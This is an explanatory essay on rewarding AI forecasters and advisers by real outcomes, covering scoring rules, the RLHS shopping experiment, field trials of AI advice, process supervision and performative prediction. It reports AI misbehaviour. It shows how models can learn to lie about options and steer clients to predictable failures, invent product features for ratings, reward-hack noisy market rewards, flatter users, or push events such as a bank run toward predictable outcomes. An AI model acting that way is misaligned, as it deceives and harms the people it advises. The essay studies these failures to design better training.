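In this example ρ is 1/9. For estimating how often flips land heads in general, 100 flips of the same hidden coin provide about as much information as 8 independent flips, and no number of flips of that coin provides more information than 9 independent flips.

The example also rewards boldness. These are the average log scores per flip for three forecasters who each repeat the same forecast throughout:

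| Forecast | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| One half | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| One third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but, over a long series, almost always comes second to whoever guessed the hidden coin correctly. A tester would need about 15 hidden coins for the honest forecaster's expected lead over one of the bold forecasters to reach two standard errors. If each hidden coin stands for a US presidential election, the test would take 60 years.

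Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning, but they doubt that current language models do this, because the models' answers aren't consistent enough. Training can still produce a similar result without any strategy. If all 32 questions in a batch depend on the same election, the rollouts that assumed the actual winner do best on all of them, and the noise doesn't cancel within the batch. The model learns who won, and more questions about the same election only reinforce that.

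Some events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect the answers to almost every question about their time. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods, so that the result of any one election is uncertain in only one period.

Researchers have measured the loss of information most carefully in American football, where analysts estimate a team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and the position of the ball. A data set covering 16 years contains 229,635 plays from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares that game's result. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) built a simplified version of football in which they could calculate the true chances exactly, then fitted a standard machine learning model to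 simulated games.

The model fitted to 4,101 games was as accurate as one fitted to a data set 56% of the size with independent outcomes. The figure was 31% with half as many games and 84% with twice as many. Using every play was still much better than using one play per game, because the extra plays cover more situations.

Shared results also make estimates look more certain than they are. When Brill and colleagues calculated 90% confidence intervals by the usual method of redrawing plays at random from the data, the intervals contained the true chance only 60% of the time. Redrawing whole games instead raised this to 71%.

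Turtel and colleagues tested whether differences between scoring rules were statistically significant by resampling individual questions, which treats the questions as independent. Their questions cover 18 months of news, and one change in US trade policy could settle many of them, so their confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Resampling groups of questions that share a cause would be fairer, but news questions aren't already grouped by cause the way sports plays are grouped by game.

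### Replacing the result with a win rate

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried to train a language model to forecast professional football games in progress. For each play, the model had to state the chance that the team with the ball would win. The betting market provided a strong estimate for comparison.

Rewarding the model by its Brier score against the actual result made its calibration worse, and the researchers identify two causes. First, the reward is noisy because each game is a single draw from the probability the model is trying to estimate. Second, the update changes the whole text to improve the final number, which over time made the written reasoning incoherent.

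To deal with the noise, they replaced the game's result in the reward with the share of past teams that won from a similar situation. Suppose the true chance of winning is 70% and two rollouts give forecasts of 70% and 80%. If the team wins, the 80% rollout scores better by 0.05, and if it loses, the 70% rollout scores better by 0.15. On average, the 70% rollout scores better by 0.01, but in seven games out of ten the update favors the 80% rollout. When the target is a past win rate of 70%, the 70% rollout scores better by 0.01 every time.

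The researchers protected the reasoning in two ways. One version of the model gives its probability without writing any reasoning. The other reasons first, but the update ignores the reasoning text and changes only how the model produces the final probability. The second version's reasoning still supported its forecasts.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on win rates became as well calibrated as the betting market when it answered directly, and better calibrated than a leading general model not trained for the task. But the small model, the general model and a simple table-based estimate all had the same Brier score, so the training taught the small model roughly what a table of past results already contained. The market did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the other forecasters lacked.

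The method depends on what counts as a similar situation. With 400 independent past cases and a true chance of 70%, the win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, whereas a single result has a standard deviation of 46 points. A narrower definition of "similar" leaves fewer cases and more noise, as Xu and colleagues also note, while a broader one introduces bias. If an unusually strong team has a 78% chance in a situation where the average team has 70%, the reward trains the model to forecast 70%, and more data won't correct the error.

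### Why single outcomes worked elsewhere

Other researchers, including Turtel and colleagues in *Future-as-Label*, have improved forecasters a great deal by training them only on noisy outcomes. Several differences could explain why this failed in football.

One reason is probably that the examples aren't independent. All the plays in a game share its result, so fifty-six plays from a game that ended in an upset push the model in the same wrong direction. News questions share some causes, but they are rarely linked as completely as plays from one game.

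The number of outcomes needed also depends on how much the model has left to learn. By the formula above, if events have a 30% chance, detecting a 20-point error takes 84 independent questions, while detecting a 2-point error takes 8,400. Models that start with poor calibration can therefore improve quickly on a few thousand outcomes. Singh and colleagues aimed for the calibration of a betting market, where the remaining errors are small. Most of the successes with news questions fell well short of that standard. Even the model that Turtel and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 questions remained well behind the market.

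The update rule matters too. Levy's failed attempt to train on real outcomes divided by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of noise. ivy0 later trained on real outcomes without that division and with much better research tools, and reports large gains for the model DeepSeek V3.1. The test had only 100 questions, which is enough to detect a lead of about 0.02 if scores typically differ by 0.1. One version won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus tournaments in March 2026, which is modest evidence that the gains were real.

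The same post defends noisy rewards by comparing them with a language model's original training, in which the model predicts the next token of a text. A good prediction sometimes counts as wrong there too, because the author made a typo. Trainers start with large updates and gradually shrink them so that the noise averages out. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that random outcomes can't teach anything, but it doesn't show that a few thousand outcomes are enough, because the original training uses trillions of tokens.

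Finance is a harder case. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed Trade-R1, a training method for financial decisions. They report that noisy market rewards led standard reinforcement learning into reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. This would be easy when many outcomes share a cause. In a rising market, for example, almost any argument for buying earns a reward. Trade-R1 adds checks on the reasoning process.

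Win rates can't simply replace outcomes for news questions, because politics doesn't produce thousands of nearly identical situations the way football does. No one can look up how often the United States drops a 50% tariff after a missed phone call. A trainer could use the share of all trade disputes that end within six weeks, but a model rewarded for matching that share would learn to ignore whatever was different about the dispute with India.

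### Catastrophes without a track record

Some of the most important events have never happened or happened only once. Analysts estimate how likely such events are in two main ways, and a trainer could reward a model's forecasts of the events that each method uses.

One way to score forecasts of a rare catastrophe is to break it into earlier steps, called precursors, that happen more often. Suppose a reactor core melts only if outside power fails (a 5% chance each year), the backup generators then fail (1%), and the operators can't restore power in time (10%). Multiplying these gives a 0.00005 chance of a meltdown each year, or one in 20,000 years. It would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to reject that estimate directly. Power cuts and generator tests are far more common, so developers can reward a model's forecasts of those steps now.

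This assumes that the list of ways a disaster can happen is complete and that the probability of each step takes account of the steps before it. Ordinary generator tests don't guarantee that. If one power cut in 50 comes from a flood that also disables the generators, their failure rate during power cuts is about 3%, not 1%, and meltdowns are three times as likely as calculated. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators.

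The other way to get enough evidence is to pool similar cases into a reference class. Nobody can test a 0.1% yearly chance of failure on one dam, but 3,000 dams provide enough cases in a single year. This assumes the dams fail independently and have similar chances of failing. An average of 0.1% could also mean that 30 neglected dams have a 10% chance each and the rest have none. A model rewarded for matching the average would then estimate a neglected dam's risk at a hundredth of its real value. Scoring the model on each dam's outcome would avoid that bias but bring back the noise of single outcomes.

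For an event like nuclear war, the only reference class may be past years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance were constant and each year independent, this record would rule out only yearly chances above about 3.6%, at the 5% level. Yearly forecasts of 0.01% and 3% are both consistent with this record, though one is 300 times the other. Crises between nuclear powers could serve as precursors, and a model could earn rewards for predicting when they begin and how far they escalate. But no such crisis has yet led to nuclear war, so there is no example of that last step to score forecasts against.

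## Scoring advice by how it turns out

In mid-January 2026, the Indian exporter in the tariff example had to ship goods at once or hold them until March. Suppose the goods are worth $100,000 and holding them costs $5,000. Shipping at once means paying the 50% duty, or $50,000. Waiting costs $30,000 in total if the duty falls to 25%, and $55,000 if it doesn't. With a chance p of a deal, the average cost of waiting in dollars is

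55,000 − 25,000p

which is below 50,000 only if p is above 20%. If the true chance was 10%, "ship now" was the better advice by $2,500 on average. The deal came anyway, and waiting turned out to be $20,000 cheaper.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by a result the decision-maker couldn't have known. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in experiments that people thought better of the same decision, and of whoever made it, when they heard it had turned out well. *Process Orientation*, an essay about decisions at work, recommends asking instead whether a decision was right given what the person knew at the time.

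Rewarding advice by its results leads to this mistake in single cases but not on average. In ten disputes like this one, waiting loses $5,000 nine times and saves $20,000 once, so a model trained on enough of them would learn to recommend shipping. The expected difference between shipping and waiting reaches two standard errors after 36 independent disputes. Advising a thousand Indian exporters in the same month doesn't add much evidence, because one announcement decides all their results.

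### Results that nobody sees

The figure of 36 is right only if the developer can work out what both choices would have cost. That is nearly possible here, because one exporter's choice doesn't affect the tariff. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a theoretical paper on paying for honest reports, describes this case. If y is an outside event and v(a, y) is the value of action a when y happens, the developer can score a recommendation by v(a, y) whether or not the client follows it.

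Most advice is harder to score because the action affects the result. If a buyer might cancel during the wait, the developer has to compare exporters who waited with others who shipped. If the exporters' costs also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $30,000, detecting the same $2,500 difference takes about 1,200 independent cases of each choice. The comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If exporters with patient buyers are more likely to wait, waiting will look safer than it is, however many cases the developer collects.

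Clients can also ignore the advice. If an exporter is told to wait but ships anyway, the result doesn't show how waiting would have turned out. If the developer drops such cases, the model learns only from clients who tend to follow its advice.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. The calculation above counts only dollars. An exporter close to bankruptcy might reasonably pay extra for certainty, and another might accept a loss to keep an old customer. Forecasting questions have resolution criteria that define how to judge the result, but two clients who ask for the same advice may need different criteria.

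### How an adviser can gain by lying

A proper scoring rule fails badly when the model forecasts each option's result, the client takes the option with the best forecast, and the rule is applied only to that forecast.

Suppose option A has a 60% chance of succeeding and option B has a 10% chance. The client takes the option with the higher forecast, and the adviser's penalty is the Brier score of the forecast for that option.

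| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Client takes | Chance of success | Adviser's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

Understating A cuts the adviser's average penalty by more than half, but it also cuts the client's chance of success by five sixths. The adviser's forecast for B is honest, and nobody tests its forecast for A because nobody tries A.

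Under a proper scoring rule, an adviser gets its best expected score on a given event by forecasting honestly, but here its advice also influences which event it is scored on. An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an average Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest at 50% and small near 0 or 100%. The adviser therefore scores best when the client takes the option with the most predictable outcome, even if that outcome is failure. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example in which the best option leads to one of several outcomes with equal probability, and another option leads to a bad outcome for certain. If the best option has four possible outcomes, an honest forecast scores 0.25 for that option and 1 for the bad one, on a version of the Brier score where 1 is perfect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the same incentive to favour the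 less variable option under the log score.

A model doesn't need to plan any of this. If a developer trained it live on clients who followed its forecasts, the rollouts that happened to underrate A would send clients to B. B would fail nine times out of ten, and the penalty each time would be 0.01. Training would then make such rollouts more common.

Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have a similar problem. Each option has its own market, and bets on the options that aren't chosen are canceled. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can therefore manipulate the canceled markets at no cost.

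*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing whether to invest in solar or wind energy. The market forecasts a two-thirds chance that solar will make a profit and a two-fifths chance that wind will. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. Each trader is scored on how much they improve the previous forecast for the option the company chooses. If the last trader honestly corrects the solar forecast and leaves the wind forecast alone, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the trader earns 2/9 of a point on average.

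This is a reason for caution about Paleka and colleagues' proposal to measure how much a model improves on the market price. The measure works for events the model can't influence. But if a client's actions depended on the model's forecasts, rewarding that improvement would encourage the model to steer the client towards whichever option the market had mispriced most.

### Trying the other option at random

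One remedy is for the client to take each option with some known probability and for the scorer to divide the score by that probability. If the client takes option a with probability R(a), and s(a) is the expected score of the forecast for a, the adviser's expected total is

Σ R(a) × s(a) / R(a) = Σ s(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total score as if the client could try every option. It can't gain by changing what the client does, and under a proper scoring rule it does best by forecasting each option honestly.

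Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. If every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant gives more weight to the unlikely ones, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

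They also prove that every option in a decision market must have some chance of being chosen. Suppose the client would never take option A after some set of forecasts, and two experts disagree only about A. Any forecast they might submit then has the same expected score for both, so the scoring rule can't make honesty the single best choice for each. With one adviser there are technical exceptions, but they are too rare to be of much practical use.

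Random choice without the reweighting is not enough. If the client takes the option with the lower forecast 5% of the time, the lie about A has a smaller average penalty than honesty, 0.113 against 0.233. The client would have to do this about a quarter of the time before that particular lie lost its advantage. With reweighting, 5% is enough, because the average penalty is then 0.33 for honesty and 0.63 for the lie.

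Choosing at random means the client sometimes takes the worse option, which in the example lowers the chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. The client could choose at random less often, but the rewards would become noisier. If the rare option is chosen 5% of the time, its score gets a weight of 20, and the standard deviation of an honest adviser's reward is about 1.13, compared with 0.10 for a plain forecast of option A. Measuring the average reward equally well would then take about 130 times as many cases.

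The client must also keep a promise to sometimes take an option that looks bad, and Chen and colleagues note that this promise may not be credible. Medical trials do assign treatments at random, but normally only while doctors are unsure which is better. The method suits small, frequent choices where a mistake does little harm. Cases where people disobey the adviser can't replace random choices, because people have reasons for disobeying and nobody knows the right weights.

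*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the reweighting to learning programs that jointly advise on repeated choices and receive only the result of the option chosen each time. The client is simulated and loses a few points when a choice is bad.

### Giving the adviser a share of the result

A client who always takes the option with the highest forecast needs a different scoring rule. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no rule that treats success and failure symmetrically, as the Brier and log scores do, can ensure that honest forecasts earn the adviser the best expected score in this case.

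In Savage's recipe for proper scoring rules, an honest forecaster's expected reward is the height of a curve G at the true probability. If the rule is symmetrical, so is G, and its lowest point is at 50%. An adviser would therefore rather be scored on an option with a 10% chance of success than on one with a 60% chance. For advice, G has to keep rising as the probability goes from 0 to 1, so that better options for the client are also better for the adviser.

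The curve G(p) = p² does this. The reward is 2p − p² if the option succeeds and −p² if it fails. In the example, the average reward is 0.36 for honesty and 0.01 for the lie. Chandak and colleagues used the same formula for questions where OpenForecaster had to name the answer, since naming an answer is like choosing an action.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the client always follows the recommendation, the adviser under every such rule in effect owns or buys shares in the client's project, and each share pays in proportion to how well the client does. Under the rule above, a share pays one point if the option succeeds, and an adviser who forecasts p gets 2p shares for a total price of p² points. Each further share costs more than the last, so the adviser keeps buying until the next one costs more than the adviser expects it to pay. The size of the purchase therefore reveals how well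 the adviser expects the client to do, and holding any shares makes the adviser want the client to succeed.

The simplest way to reward advice by how it turns out is to give the adviser a fixed share of the result, such as a percentage of the profit, with no forecast required. In machine learning, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the client's result as the model's reward. The table compares the honest forecasts with the lie under each method, and higher numbers are better.

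| Method | Average reward for honesty | Average reward for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the option taken | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The same, with 5% random choice | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| The same, with reweighting | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| Shares at rising prices | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Fixed share of the result | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a scoring rule reliably produces the best recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about only one property of the recommendation's consequences, their expected value to the client. It can't also reward the adviser for accurately reporting the worst case or the range of possible outcomes. If it did, two options with the same expected value could earn the adviser different amounts, and the adviser would sometimes recommend a slightly worse option because its details were easier to predict.

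The client can avoid this problem by using two models. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result. The other, which has no influence on the choice, forecasts that action's consequences and receives an ordinary proper score.

*Joint Scoring Rules* uses competition instead. Two or more forecasters predict the result of every option, and the client believes the most favorable forecast for each. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero, so one gains only what the others lose, and together they gain nothing by agreeing on a lie. If the first forecaster gives A a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 60%, the second can say 60%. The client then takes A, and the second forecaster's Brier score is better than the first's by 0.30 on average. However, this works only if the forecasters know about the same things, and two copies of one model that both underrate A would never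 correct each other.

### Ratings before and after the result

Developers mostly reward advice by asking raters what they think of it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to ask raters later.

The main setting was an online shop. A chatbot has the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer sees only some of this information and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one product or none. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. Buying a product that meets the requirement is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, which is 1 if the customer buys the cheapest.

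The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger Llama model simulated the customers and raters in training. In one version, the rater gave its preference as soon as the conversation ended. In the other, it first learned what the customer had bought and whether the product met the requirement.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value to customers fell below zero. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but this chatbot claimed that two did. The model trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none did.

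Both models then advised 200 people, who could ask about the price and the feature they needed. One model or the other had written the answers in advance.

| | Immediate ratings in training | Hindsight ratings in training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
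| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for training. Right after the conversation, people were about equally happy with the two chatbots, so a developer could not have told from their ratings which one was misleading them.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the adviser can influence. A rater who has only read the advice has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice shapes that guess. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on how attractively the chatbot described the product. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, since the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the simulator's mistakes. But the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator scores too highly.

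Hindsight ratings reward good outcomes more than accurate predictions, which is probably why the model didn't learn to steer customers towards predictable failures. Unseen results are still a problem, though a milder one, because people in the human study who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase, that customer would be worse off, but their second rating would not show it.

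The experiment is also an easier case than most questions about careers or relationships, because the result of a purchase was available at once in a table and one feature decided most of its value.

### Following real people for weeks

Two field trials measured what happened to people who got advice from a model. Neither trial used these outcomes to train the model, but together they show what kind of reward a model trained that way would receive.

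*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a randomly assigned control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

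The personal advice didn't make people any happier than the control group's conversation about hobbies. Right afterward, the advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, by 0.09 on a scale that combined several questionnaires. By the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

Without the control group, a developer could easily have concluded that the advice worked, because people who followed the personal advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. But in the control group, where people talked about hobbies, the corresponding difference was 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may both follow suggestions and feel better later. Rewarding a model whenever a user followed its advice and felt better would credit the model for the user's motivation.

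Rewarding the model whenever people follow its advice would be worse. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice after conversations in which the model flattered them more. They also followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, so someone acting on a recommendation is weak evidence that it was good.

Giving the model personal information about the user was the only design feature that helped. It raised the share of users who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice given without that information. All of these results rely on users' own reports, including whether they followed the advice.

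The results of business advice are more objective. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4-based mentor on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. The entrepreneurs ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops, and reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months.

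On average, the mentor made no detectable difference, with an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations and an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But results differed by how well the businesses had been doing before the trial, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. Owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse with the mentor. Those above the median did about 15% better, though the evidence for this gain is weak because its interval includes zero.

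The 2024 working paper attributed the split to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no sign that the questions or the advice explain it, and instead attributes it to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out.

If this is right, it complicates rewards based on results. The mentor offered three to five suggestions in reply to each question, and a profit figure isn't enough to tell which one the owner tried. Similar advice would also have earned a positive reward from half of the users and a negative reward from the other half. That difference could be useful, because a model that knew enough about each business might learn to give struggling owners fewer suggestions, or ones that are hard to carry out badly. A reviewer who read only the advice would have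 no reason to ask for either.

But the signal would be very weak. Monthly profits before the trial ranged from 2,650 Kenyan shillings at the 5th percentile to more than 55,000 at the 95th, so a 10% effect would be impossible to detect in one business. Hundreds of businesses and a control group were barely enough to measure the effect of one fixed mentor. A training run has to compare many slightly different versions of the advice.

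A simulation can avoid both the noise and the missing counterfactual, because the same simulated person can live through the same events twice with different advice. Stanford's business school describes a study that did something similar with financial advice. Simulated people followed advice from ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash through job losses and stock market slumps. The advice nudged them towards habits that economists recommend, such as building up savings and moving to safer investments later in life. But a simulation includes only the risks and goals its designers chose, so advice may do well there mainly because it matches their economic assumptions.

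### Asking whether someone will regret it

ivy0's June 2026 post proposes turning advice back into forecasting. Alongside questions about world events, the last two versions of that model trained on personal questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" The larger aim is a model that predicts what users would be happy with in retrospect, after following its advice, instead of what they will like now.

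Those two versions seemed to do best on later Metaculus questions, but they also trained on a wider range of other material, so the regret questions may have contributed nothing. The post gives no separate result for the regret questions and doesn't explain how anyone determined whether a person felt regret.

Regret forecasts have the same attraction as the hindsight ratings, because users decide for themselves what counts as a good result after seeing it. But choosing between two options takes a forecast for each. If 30% of people in some situation regret leaving their job and 50% regret staying, leaving looks like the better choice, even though the 30% alone might seem like a reason to stay. The model has to make both forecasts, and each person's outcome can be used to check only the one for the option they chose.

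With two forecasts, the incentive to lie returns. Suppose the user takes the option with the lower forecast of regret, and the trainer scores only that forecast. The model then scores best by steering users towards options where their feelings are easy to predict, including ones they will almost certainly regret. Regret also depends partly on how the user imagines the other option would have turned out. Someone who never learns how the other job would have gone may feel no regret about a poor choice.

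### Recommending an action or forecasting each one

A developer who wants a useful AI adviser can reward it based on how its recommendations turn out, or train a model to forecast how each option would turn out and let people use those forecasts to choose.

A forecaster is easier to train to be honest than an adviser. In a backtest, people made their choices before the model saw the question. If the question is whether a company that chose option A succeeded, the model can't make the company choose option B instead, so understating A's chances only lowers its expected score. The model has an incentive to lie when it trains on the results of people who act on its forecasts.

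Past choices have a different flaw, which is that people made them for reasons. Suppose an emergency loan lowers a troubled company's risk of bankruptcy from 50% to 40% and a healthy company's risk from 5% to 4%. Troubled companies make up 80% of those that borrow and 20% of those that don't. The bankruptcy rates are then

- with a loan: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4% = 32.8%
- without a loan: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

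A forecaster that can't tell healthy companies from troubled ones will earn its best possible score by answering 33% and 14%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a manager who relied on them would turn down a loan that helps every company. More training would not fix this, because the forecasts correctly answer the question the trainer asked. The scores reward predicting what happens to companies that take loans, but the manager needs to know what a loan would do to this company. Better information about each company brings the answers to these two questions closer together, and data from randomized trials makes them the same.

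Rewarding recommendations by results avoids this error if enough of the choices are random, since the model then learns from the effects of its advice. But the developer has to reduce a good result to one number before training starts. A forecasting model can let the client decide what counts as a good result. For example, it might give one exporter the average cost of waiting and another the chance of losing a customer.

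This freedom gives the client more work. Comparing the possible consequences of several options is harder than judging whether one actual result was good, and the way the forecasts are presented may sway the client. The Kenyan trial suggests that this difficulty matters in practice, since the owners who gained seem to have differed from those who lost in how they chose among suggestions.

For now, the forecaster seems safer where good data exist on every option. It can learn from past data, and its mistakes are easier to find because each forecast can be compared with what happened to people who took that option. Rewarding recommendations directly makes most sense for frequent, low-stakes choices whose results everyone agrees how to measure.

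### Judging the reasoning instead

A third possibility is to ignore results and grade how the adviser reached its recommendation. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they can understand and supervise the reasoning at each step, whereas outcome-based training adjusts the whole system to improve the final result.

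One of Ought's examples is a business adviser. An outcome-based version would train on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and learn whatever produced the best long-term returns. A process-based version would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine them thoroughly. Ought also describes a compromise, in which a predictor of long-term results chooses among several actions that look about equally good to the supervisor.

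They argue that many important decisions, such as those about policy, produce no usable outcome to train on, and that a powerful system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure of success. The flattery in the British trial hints at how this could start if a developer measured success by whether people followed the advice. Grading the reasoning also avoids outcome bias, because "Ship now" would get a good grade in January whatever was announced in February.

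*Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Holden Karnofsky to Paul Christiano, and notes that researchers now also call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The supervisor considers the long-term consequences when approving a step, but training never rewards the step for what it later leads to.

The main objection is that a supervisor who judges advice before its results are known can be fooled. The immediate ratings in the shopping experiment were made this way, and training on them taught a chatbot to invent features. Stuhlmüller and Byun would answer that their supervisor examines the evidence with good tools, while the simulated raters had only the conversation. A supervisor with the product table would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution. That answer is convincing where the facts are available, but weaker for the Kenyan businesses,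 where the harm apparently came from what owners did with the advice and only the later profits revealed it.

Supervising an adviser's reasoning also limits it to advice that its supervisors can recognize as good. They would give a poor grade to an unusual recommendation that works for reasons nobody understands. This would discourage some sound advice, but it would also protect against unsound advice.

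The exporter's decision shows how the two kinds of grading can be combined. The adviser's estimate of the chance of a deal is a forecast, which can be scored against outcomes across many disputes. Getting from that forecast to a recommendation is arithmetic, which a supervisor can check the same day. If an adviser put the chance at 10% and recommended shipping, and a deal was then reached, it would get a poor score for the forecast and full marks for the recommendation, even though waiting would have been cheaper. This works when a decision depends on a few probabilities and known costs. For someone wondering whether to change careers, most of the difficulty is in working out what they would lose either way, which neither later events nor a supervisor can easily settle.

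## When the forecast changes the outcome

A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if the forecaster can't influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring, and most work on the subject shares it, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption held for the tariff question.

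A forecast that people read often changes the outcome. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts congestion on a road. Drivers may then take other routes and the congestion disappears, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

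Asking a forecasting question can change the outcome. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reciting a list of cryptocurrency terms. Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the terms were part of an $84,000 market on what people would say during the call. A model trained on that market would have been scored on an event that the market prompted.

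### A forecast that helps to cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. The higher the forecast, the more depositors panic. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, which means that f(p) = p. Here the only self-consistent forecast is 50%. The average Brier score works out to

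f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast gets the worst score in the table. A forecaster can normally reduce the error in the forecast but not the unpredictability of the event. Here, publishing 0% adds an error of 0.01 but cuts the unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.09. The score therefore rewards pushing the bank towards a more predictable outcome and then overstating how certain that outcome is.

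Publishing 100% earns the same score as publishing 0% but makes a run nine times as likely. Publishing the honest forecast of 50% also does harm, because it makes a run five times as likely as publishing 0% does.

Few forecasts would move people this much on their own, but several models may push their readers in the same direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Depositors who consulted different models would often get forecasts with similar errors.

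### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two senses in which a predictor can be best. A stable predictor has the lowest error on the outcomes that follow from its own use, with those outcomes held fixed. An optimal predictor has the lowest error when each predictor is scored on the outcomes that follow from its own use. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% is stable, while forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal.

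The two also differ when a forecast has less influence. One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Applied to a loan, the chance of default might be 60% if the bank forecasts 50%, and rise by 0.2 points for every point the bank adds to its forecast. Their formulas then give

- a stable forecast of 50% + 10% / (1 − 0.2) = 62.5%
- an optimal forecast of 50% + 10% / (1 − 0.4) = 66.7%

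The stable forecast exactly matches the true chance of default. If the bank issues the optimal forecast instead, the true chance is 63.3%, so the forecast overstates the risk by 3.3 points. The optimal forecast improves the average Brier score by only about 0.001, so it would take a great many loans to detect this advantage in training.

Repeated retraining tends to lead to the stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper starts by publishing a 20% chance of a run for each of many similar banks. Runs hit 26% of them, so the retrained model predicts 26%. The next round of outcomes raises the forecast to 30.8%, and it gradually approaches 50% over later rounds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the error measure is well behaved and the predictions have a weak enough effect on events, but it can fail to converge if these conditions aren't met.

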